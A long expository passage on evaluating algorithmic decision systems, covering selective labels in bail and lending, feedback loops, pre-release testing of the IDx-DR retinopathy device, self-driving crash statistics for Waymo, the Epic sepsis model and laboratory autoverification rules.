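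The problem is harsher in medicine. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose outcome was hidden by the treatment decision, and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to the second group. This makes clear which outcomes are guesses, but the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who made the decision.

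#### What the bail study did about it

New York's judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and nobody can know how many of the others would have come to court. A model could therefore seem better than the judges just because its predictions about the defendants they jailed cannot be checked.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Within a given courthouse and period, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did, the additional people they jailed would all have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did.

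The researchers could then take everyone the lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and simulate jailing more of them, starting with those the model ranked as riskiest. With this method, matching the second group's reduction in missed court dates required raising the jailing rate by 2.8 points rather than 6.6. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. It assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting risks that the data missed, and the team's checks found no sign that they were.

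The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. Judges had jailed some of these defendants, so the team assumed they would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar files. In the journal version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) report up to 24.7 percent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 percent fewer people in jail with no more crime. "Crime" in these New York figures means failure to appear in court.

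The assumption about similar files could be wrong. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the data don't record tattoos. The simulation would then assume that those defendants would miss court only as often as young defendants without one. The team tested the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates fell to about 14 percent, more than half of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19 percent, a little under half.

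The model probably ranked defendants better than the judges did, but how much better depends on defendants whose behaviour nobody observed. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the ranking completely, but real judges override risk scores. The team presents its figures as the potential effect of a decision aid and says only a pilot could measure the actual effect.

### Feedback loops

When a lender retrains its model on the customers the old model accepted, the old model's decisions shape the new training set, creating a feedback loop. If the model wrongly approves a type of applicant, those customers default and the next version learns to avoid them, but if it wrongly refuses a type, the lender never sees whether they would have repaid, so the next version keeps refusing them.

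*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this can go as wrong as the model's design allows. The proof uses a tiny example, restated here in terms of lending. Nine in ten applicants are type A, one in ten are type B, and all of them would repay. The model contains a single number, between zero and some maximum, that sets how strongly it favours type B. It approves everybody when that number is zero and only type B when it is any higher.

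If the lender could see every outcome, retraining would set the number to zero. But a lender whose number starts slightly above zero has only type B customers, who all repay, and retraining on them pushes the number to its maximum. Its accounts show a perfect repayment record, but it keeps refusing nine in ten applicants, all of whom would repay.

The example shows how bad the loop can get, but it isn't evidence of how bad the loop usually is. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues keep refused applicants in the training set, give each a range for the chance that they would have repaid, and train the model against the worst case within that range. In a simulation of lending, this came close to the performance of a model trained with every outcome known. However, the range must be both believable and narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but teaches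 the model little.

Human inconsistency used to weaken such loops. If recruiters reject nearly everyone from an unfamiliar college but occasionally interview one on a whim, those interviews can show that the habit was mistaken. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* formally models this effect. In the model, an algorithm can reduce the bias it learns from people if their decisions were noisy enough, though it will rarely remove the bias completely. The bail study also depended on inconsistency, in this case between judges. Software that applies one threshold to everybody removes this inconsistency, and with it much of the evidence its owner would need to find its errors.

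### Random exceptions and what they cost

An organisation can deliberately let a random share of cases go against the model's decision. Suppose the invented lender now has 100,000 applicants. Its model refuses 13,500 of them, and the lender approves one in ten of those at random. Of these 1,350 people, about 400 default and 950 repay. At $5,000 lost on each default and $500 earned on each good customer, this costs the lender about $1.5 million. The lender learns that roughly 70 percent of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, to within two or three percentage points, and it gains outcomes for training the next model. It could spend less by choosing mainly applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn less about the others.

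Exceptions can be much cheaper where a single wrong decision costs less. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated environment for testing debt collection policies, found that a random share of 8 percent lowered the collector's expected score by about 0.5 percent, or roughly $1.50 per decision. It did not measure the effect on the cash the collector receives.

Exceptions can target cases where the algorithm's predictions are uncertain, instead of being completely random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used a large US company's data on applicants for professional jobs to compare two models for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with equal predictions, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. Both models updated their predictions as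 results came in.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model that only predicts | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

The model that explored raised the hiring rate less than the other model, but both did far better than the recruiters. The hiring rates are estimates because outcomes were missing here too. Li and colleagues knew the results only for applicants the company had interviewed, and used them to estimate the results for similar applicants who were not interviewed. This approach is more plausible here than in bail, since the recruiters saw little beyond the résumé. The label is still the company's decision to hire, which may not match how well someone does the job, although performance ratings for a small group of hired workers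 were consistent with the hiring results.

How serious the ethical problem is depends on what the exception does to the person. An unexpected interview takes an afternoon and may lead to a job. A loan to someone who can't repay it may ruin their credit record, while the lender and later applicants get most of the benefit from what the lender learns. A lender could reduce the harm by keeping the loans small and not pursuing people who default. This would make the experiment more expensive, but the lender, who wants the data, would bear the cost.

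In bail, releasing defendants at random would put potential victims at risk without their consent. Jailing people at random to test whether the model was right to release them would be indefensible, and it would also teach nothing, because nobody learns what a jailed person would have done if released. Random decisions are also open to the objection that they treat people with the same score differently. That objection has some force, but a fixed threshold that nobody can check may be treating a whole group wrongly for years.

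### Documenting and testing the data

Researchers and regulators have responded to these faults mainly by asking for documentation. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, what it contains and how it was labelled. A model card reports how well a model performs and which uses it is meant for. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation and an appropriate level of accuracy.

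Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that missing outcomes can undermine all of this. An accuracy figure calculated from observed cases, such as the 98.8 percent that a model card for the invented lender could truthfully report, may overstate performance where it matters most. The documents may also leave out the people a regulator should ask about.

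It would be more honest to report the lender's accuracy as a range, from 85.5 percent if all 135 refusals were wrong to 99 percent if all were right. The lender's records cannot narrow that range without further evidence or assumptions.

Researchers can still answer some questions when the ranges are wide. Liu and colleagues give a test for one pair of measures, the error rate and the difference in approval rates between two groups. It checks whether any assumption about the missing outcomes would make the present rule an efficient compromise between accuracy and fairness. If none would, the method constructs another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This matters in US employment law, where a less discriminatory alternative can make a hiring procedure unlawful. The work is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software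 and applications to real data are still in development.

A lender can do some checks on representativeness without outcome data. It has application data for everybody, so it can compare the people in its training set with all its applicants and see which kinds of applicant are underrepresented. It can also compare approval rates between groups. Comparing error rates is harder, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, because a calculation that uses only accepted people can miss the real disparity. A second model can fill in the missing labels, but the fairness result then depends on that model's errors.

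Giving more weight to groups that are rare in the data helps only if the data include some of their members. The best remedy is a test sample that represents everyone the system will assess, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that organisations rarely have one.

Documentation should also cover the old decision rules, which datasets often omit. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a lender can more safely extrapolate to applicants it refused if it knows exactly which policy it applied and has recorded every change. Staff can easily note each scorecard, cut-off and manual override at the time, but reconstructing these records later may be impossible.

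### When the deployer can't see the training data

Most of these checks require access to the training data. An organisation lacks that access when it puts a case to a general language model, which another company has trained on vast amounts of text. It cannot count who appears in that text or see which outcomes are missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this a "provenance gap". Downloading the model doesn't close the gap, because the download contains what the model learned but not the text it learned from. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of the training content, but the summary is not detailed enough to show whether, for example, the text includes few self-employed borrowers.

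The label is also harder to identify for a language model than for a scorecard. A scorecard predicts an outcome that somebody defined, such as a payment 90 days late. A language model has learned to continue text and to give answers that its trainers preferred. If a lender asks it whether an applicant is "creditworthy", the answer may reflect how likely such people are to repay or how people write about them. Asking for the chance of a payment 90 days late makes the question clearer, but the model may never have learned from suitable cases.

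The organisation therefore has to rely much more on its own test cases. These should be recent and unpublished, since the model may have been trained on a public dataset and memorised the answers. They also need to include outcomes for people the organisation would normally refuse, which makes it more valuable to accept some of these people at random. If staff give the model old decisions as examples to follow, they reintroduce the proxies and gaps in the organisation's records.

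Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording each decision from the source data and any documents the system retrieved through to the action and its effects. Such a record can show that the model read the wrong payslip, but not why it treats a certain kind of payslip as a bad sign.

Widespread use of one model would also make missing outcomes more common. An applicant refused by one lender may now get a loan from another with a different scorecard, and the credit bureau then records whether they repay. If most lenders use the same model, they will tend to refuse the same people, and no lender's records will show whether those people would have repaid.

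## Testing before release

An organisation that cannot inspect a model's training data can still test the model on cases with known answers. Before looking at any results, the testers should write down which people the test covers, what counts as the right answer, what they will compare the system with, how well it must do to pass and which version of the software they are testing. If they leave any of these open, somebody can later choose whichever option makes the system look best.

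The choice of reference standard alone can change a test's result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded retinal photographs under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR, the autonomous screening device, caught 91 percent of the patients who needed a referral under one set and 68 percent under the other. A company that chose its criteria after the test could truthfully advertise the 91 percent figure.

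The care a patient would get without the device matters just as much. A device that misses one case in eight is better than no examination, but it may be worse than seeing a good specialist.

A test result also applies only to the version of the product that was tested. The maker of IDx-DR later paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two, and ran a new trial at eight US clinics. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company publicly registered its pass marks on 29 March 2023, nearly four weeks after enrolment began and eight months before it ended.

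### The retinopathy trial of 2017

The trial that supported the original device's authorisation is still a useful model. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices between January and July 2017. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

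For the reference standard, certified photographers then took a second set of photographs, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing what the software had reported. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye had macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or more than mild retinopathy.

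IDx, the device's maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. To keep IDx away from the results, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, did all the maintenance and held the images until the data were final.

After discussion with the FDA, the team set pass marks for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears).

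| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The device passed on both measures. Its estimated sensitivity was above the 85 percent target, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8 percent. The trial therefore ruled out a true sensitivity of 75 percent but did not establish that the true figure exceeds 85 percent.

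The software failed to flag 25 of the 198 patients with the disease. Most of the 25 had moderate cases, and the reading centre's photographs showed sight-threatening disease in only one.

#### Patients without a usable result

Those accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial, including 40 whom the reading centre never finished grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent and specificity to 89.8 percent, and both would still have passed.

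The software rejected the photographs of the other 33 people as too poor to use, and 10 of these people had the disease. The main drawback for such patients is an extra appointment with a specialist, but a clinic with many cataract patients should expect more of these appointments.

The trial also ran short of people with the disease, so partway through, the team began recruiting patients with high blood sugar, who accounted for 101 of the 198 cases. The analysis corrected specificity for this change in recruitment but not sensitivity. If these patients had more advanced disease than usual, the software may have detected it more easily than it would in an ordinary clinic.

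#### Why the laboratory result was higher

An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. In that test, experts had judged the same flat photographs as the software, so disease that the photographs didn't show could not count as a miss. In the clinics, novices took the photographs for the software, and the reference photographs were better. The laboratory images were probably also less representative of ordinary patients. The 87 percent measured in the clinics is therefore the relevant number for a clinic deciding whether to buy the device.

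The trial's weakest point is its comparison with doctors, because no ophthalmologist examined these patients for that purpose. Abràmoff and colleagues instead cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases on the same severity scale. Those studies had different patients, and the range is so wide that we can infer little from it about any particular doctor. The trial shows that the device met a fixed standard, but not that it does better than the care people would otherwise get.

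### What the rates mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 91 percent, the results look like this:

| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 87 | 81 | 168 |
| Told to return in a year | 13 | 819 | 832 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

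Nearly half of the 168 referrals are false positives. The 13 missed patients are only 1.6 percent of those told to return in a year, so the risk to any one person in that group is low, but those 13 still don't get the referral they need.

These shares depend on how common the disease is. About 24 percent of the patients in the trial's analysis had it, and at that rate three quarters of referrals would be correct. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, found a specificity of 99.7 percent, much higher than the American device's, but only 71.4 percent of its positive results were correct. Those figures imply that fewer than 1 in 100 of the patients had the disease.

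Whether 13 missed patients is acceptable depends on what would have happened without the device. If half of the 1,000 saw an ophthalmologist that year, and the ophthalmologist caught 73 percent of cases, about 37 of the 100 would get a diagnosis. The device would find 87 if everyone used it and the people it referred kept their appointments. But if a negative result leads someone to cancel a specialist's examination, the device could leave that patient worse off.

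### Retinal screening since 2025

Evidence from ordinary clinics broadly supports the trial, though results differ widely between places. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a review by Joseph and colleagues, who pooled 34 real-world studies of such systems and found a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. The type of camera and the income level of the setting explained some of the variation.

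Those averages cover only images good enough to grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compares the device with ophthalmologists' examinations and reports results with and without patients whose photographs were unusable or missing. Including those patients lowered sensitivity and specificity at every level of disease. A clinic needs the lower figures to know how many of its patients will get a correct answer, though it can reasonably look at both sets if it sends every unusable case to a specialist.

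A system with good overall results can also be weak on one type of disease. At a community health centre in Moga, India, a different system had a sensitivity of 78.9 percent and a specificity of 98.1 percent for disease that needed a referral. According to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, its sensitivity for macular oedema was only 26.5 percent, or about 9 of 34 eyes. The sample is small, but macular oedema can destroy central vision, so a buyer should ask for a separate pass mark for it.

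Manufacturers have kept to the design of the 2017 trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trials with more than 1,200 patients, which compared a rival system, AEYE-DS, with a reading centre. The system's maker employed some of the authors, so here too the design has to stop the people with most to gain from influencing the results.

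### When a test finds no failures

The software in the 2017 trial flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. A device that misses one such patient in ten would still flag all 16 about 19 percent of the time, so the result is not conclusive.

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can use this to find the largest p at which seeing no failures is still plausible, which by convention means a chance of at least 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

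If there are no failures in 250 test cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. The true rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a year if the system handled 100,000 cases in that time. For the 16 patients with proliferative disease, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 17 percent.

Tests for rare harms must be very large. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in no more than 1 case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without any instances of it. If one instance occurs, the upper bound on the harm's rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, so they need roughly 47,000 cases in all.

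The count of test cases must include only those in which the failure could have happened. Among 250 patients screened for a disease that affects one in ten, about 25 have the disease, and only they can be false negatives. If the software misses none of them, the test rules out only miss rates above about 11 percent.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the tests are independent. Two photographs of the same person don't count as separate tests, and 250 loan applications from one town in one month may all lack the feature that would have caused the software to fail. The rule also covers only the kinds of cases in the test, so testing a car on sunny days doesn't limit how often it will fail in snow, no matter how many days it drives without trouble.

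### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013. Just to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. Google's had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

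Even safer cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance needed to detect an improvement. If h is the human death rate per mile and r the lower rate of the driverless cars, the number of miles is approximately

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

Using 1.645 limits to 5 percent the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer, and using 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Cars that are 20 percent safer would need about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years for the same fleet. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are much harder to detect. Cars that are 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles.

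Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Police and other records showed about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and it would take 161 million miles to show that self-driving cars had a rate 20 percent lower. Even so, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public started using them. They recommended simulations, tests of particular situations, limited pilots and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

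Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars covered about 74,000 driverless miles there that year, too few to show whether they were safer than human drivers, who at the national rate would cause no injuries over most stretches of that length. The statistical case that Waymo's cars are safer came from years of carrying passengers.

### The driverless crash record

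By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is ample for comparing injuries with those of human drivers, but still too little for comparing deaths. At the 2013 rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over that distance, too few to measure a modest improvement. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries in its published results.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims from Waymo's work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, provides a more independent check in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas.

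| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own figures | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location; injuries also adjusted for underreporting | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | Waymo |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer property claims; 92% fewer injury claims | Waymo and Swiss Re |
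| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS |

Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected from its benchmark. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits its car from behind, which the car can do little to prevent.

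Teoh and colleagues work for an institute funded entirely by car insurers. Insurers have an interest in knowing the true risk, but also in how the car insurance market develops. The study is a preprint, and it relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, an essential figure that no federal rule requires companies to report. Other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so these results apply only to Waymo.

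#### Disputes over comparability

Most objections concern what counts as a crash. During the study period, driverless car companies had to report any contact that caused damage, including scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes to the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the comparison because data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through.

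Waymo deals with this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. That figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.57 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower.

Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 22 percent of the 736 incidents across all companies, a figure that includes doubtful cases. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case; otherwise all three discussed it. The test is subjective, and the researchers knew that every description involved a self-driving car.

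However, the result would hold even if the researchers had wrongly dismissed many crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed the test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rates would be equal only if about 140 more Waymo crashes should have passed.

The differences between cities are harder to explain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Location could also matter, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area,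 including its quieter parts, while Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use most. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35 percent.

The human averages include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and a city might prefer to compare a robotaxi with a sober driver in a new car. The insurance study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern safety features. Waymo's reductions were 86 percent for property claims and 90 percent for injury claims, only two points smaller than against all cars. No comparison in the table isolates sober and attentive drivers.

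*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every company that reports to the federal regulator. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections. But the method cannot show who is safer, because a company whose crashes doubled in every category would have the same mix.

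The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is now strong, because different researchers using different records have found large reductions. It covers only the places and conditions in which the cars have driven, which analysts note are urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmarks exclude motorways, so the figures do not support a claim about driving at 70 miles an hour. The figures also average over years of software updates, and a new version could be better or worse than the average.

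### The Epic sepsis model

Waymo and the insurers' researchers reached similar conclusions. But when outsiders checked a prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals were using, they found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. If the score crosses a threshold the hospital has set, the software alerts staff.

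Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The usual summary of such a test is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

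*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the study examined, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At these rates, in 1,000 stays the model would catch 23 sepsis cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

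#### Why the results differed

Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

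The Michigan team also ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This was essential because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a score that then rises is correct but gives the doctor no new information, so counting it would credit the software with the doctor's own suspicion.

Exposing both problems took people who defined success differently and tested the model on their own patients. More cases from the same three health systems would not have exposed either one. A later study found that the model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that most need a good warning.

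#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust with data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. This time, Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with what outsiders found.

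False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or double its alarms without knowing it.

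The model's measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. The AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 counts each hospital encounter once. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction during the stay separately, it fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies of sepsis models count by patient. Someone who stays for two weeks receives hundreds of scores, and under that method a single high score is enough for the model to get credit for the patient. The lower figures better reflect the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

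The 2026 results may slightly overstate the new version's performance. It was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. However, the hospitals found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change to the new version. A silent test, in which the software produces scores that nobody sees, would prevent alerts from affecting the results, but the hospitals relied on their alerts for care and could not switch them off. A hospital that has not yet installed such a model can first run it silently on its own patients for a few months.

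The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. An accurate alert helps only if it reaches staff before they would have acted anyway and they respond in a useful way.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

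## Choosing which cases go to a person

A system that passes its tests will still handle some kinds of cases worse than others. Its owner can let it decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to a person, as lenders do when a loan officer reviews applicants whose scores fall near the cut-off. Sending fewer cases to a person saves more work, but safety depends on whether those cases include the ones the software would get wrong.

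### Fixed rules in medical laboratories

Hospital laboratories have worked this way for years. Traditionally, a specialist checked every blood test result before the doctor saw it, to catch clotted samples, mislabelled tubes and faulty machines. With autoverification, software sends a result straight to the patient's record if it satisfies every rule the laboratory has written, and holds it for a specialist if it breaks any. The software decides only whether a measurement is believable enough to send out, and does not diagnose patients.

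Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, lists the rules at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey. The software checks a potassium result as follows:

1. **Control samples.** Staff regularly measure samples whose contents they know. If the analyser gets these wrong, automatic release stops.
2. **Instrument flags.** The analyser reports problems such as a clot in the sample. It also measures signs of burst red blood cells, which leak potassium and raise the reading.
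3. **Range limits.** The result must lie within the normal range. For many other tests the laboratory widens that range to allow for measurement error. A dangerously high or low result always goes to a specialist, and staff notify the doctor.
4. **Comparison with the last result.** If the patient had the same test in the past 90 days, the two results may differ by at most 14.4 percent.
5. **Agreement with other tests.** Some combinations are impossible or suspicious, such as very high potassium together with low calcium, which suggests that an additive from another kind of tube got into the blood.

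The 14.4 percent limit in the fourth rule is 1.96 × √2 × √(a² + w²), where a is the analyser's variation and w is the normal variation within one person, both in percent. Chance alone should produce a larger change only about 5 percent of the time. If a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 4.7, the software holds the result even though both values are normal, because the second tube may contain someone else's blood.

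At Çanakkale the software released 71 percent of individual results, but it released every result for only 21 percent of tubes. One tube serves several tests, and a single held result keeps the tube on the specialist's list. If each result passed independently 71 percent of the time, all the results for a tube with four or five tests would pass 18 to 25 percent of the time. A laboratory that advertises the percentage of results released may save its specialists less work than a buyer expects.

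Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) add that software should hold a result if the patient's age or sex is missing, and that staff must be able to stop automatic release at any moment. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals also uses rules to send some requests to a person.

#### How many bad results get through

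The best error figures come from *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019), which tested rules for four blood-clotting tests at a hospital in Shenyang, China. For two months the software made its decisions without releasing any results, while a technologist and a specialist checked every sample as before.

| | May 2017 | June 2017, with an extra rule |
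|---|---|---|
| Samples | 13,949 | 14,295 |
| Passed by the software | 10,828 | 11,257 |
| Passed, but the reviewers would have stopped them | 5 | 0 |
| Held, with a real problem | 858 | 892 |
| Held unnecessarily | 2,263 | 2,146 |

The five bad samples in May contained small clots that the instrument had not detected. The team added a rule for the combinations of results that such clots produce, and in June the software passed no bad samples. At May's rate it would have passed about five, and the chance of passing none by luck is about half a percent, so the new rule probably helped. By the rule of three, the true rate in June could still have been as high as 1 in 3,750. The drawback of this caution is that more than 70 percent of the held samples had nothing wrong with them.

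The reference standard was the reviewers' opinion, and reviewers miss errors too. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* estimates that about 1 in 1,000 tubes, and probably more, contain the wrong patient's blood. At that rate, about 14 of June's tubes would have been wrong. Some may have gone unnoticed, because if two healthy people's tubes are swapped, both results can look normal to the software and to the specialist. It is also possible that the hospital labels its tubes unusually well, or that the software held all the wrong ones.

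Smaller checks provide weaker evidence that a system is accurate. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Beijing in which senior staff reviewed 151 of the 4,540 thyroid results that the software had passed and found no errors. That finding is compatible with an error rate of up to 2 percent, or about 90 bad results among the 4,540.

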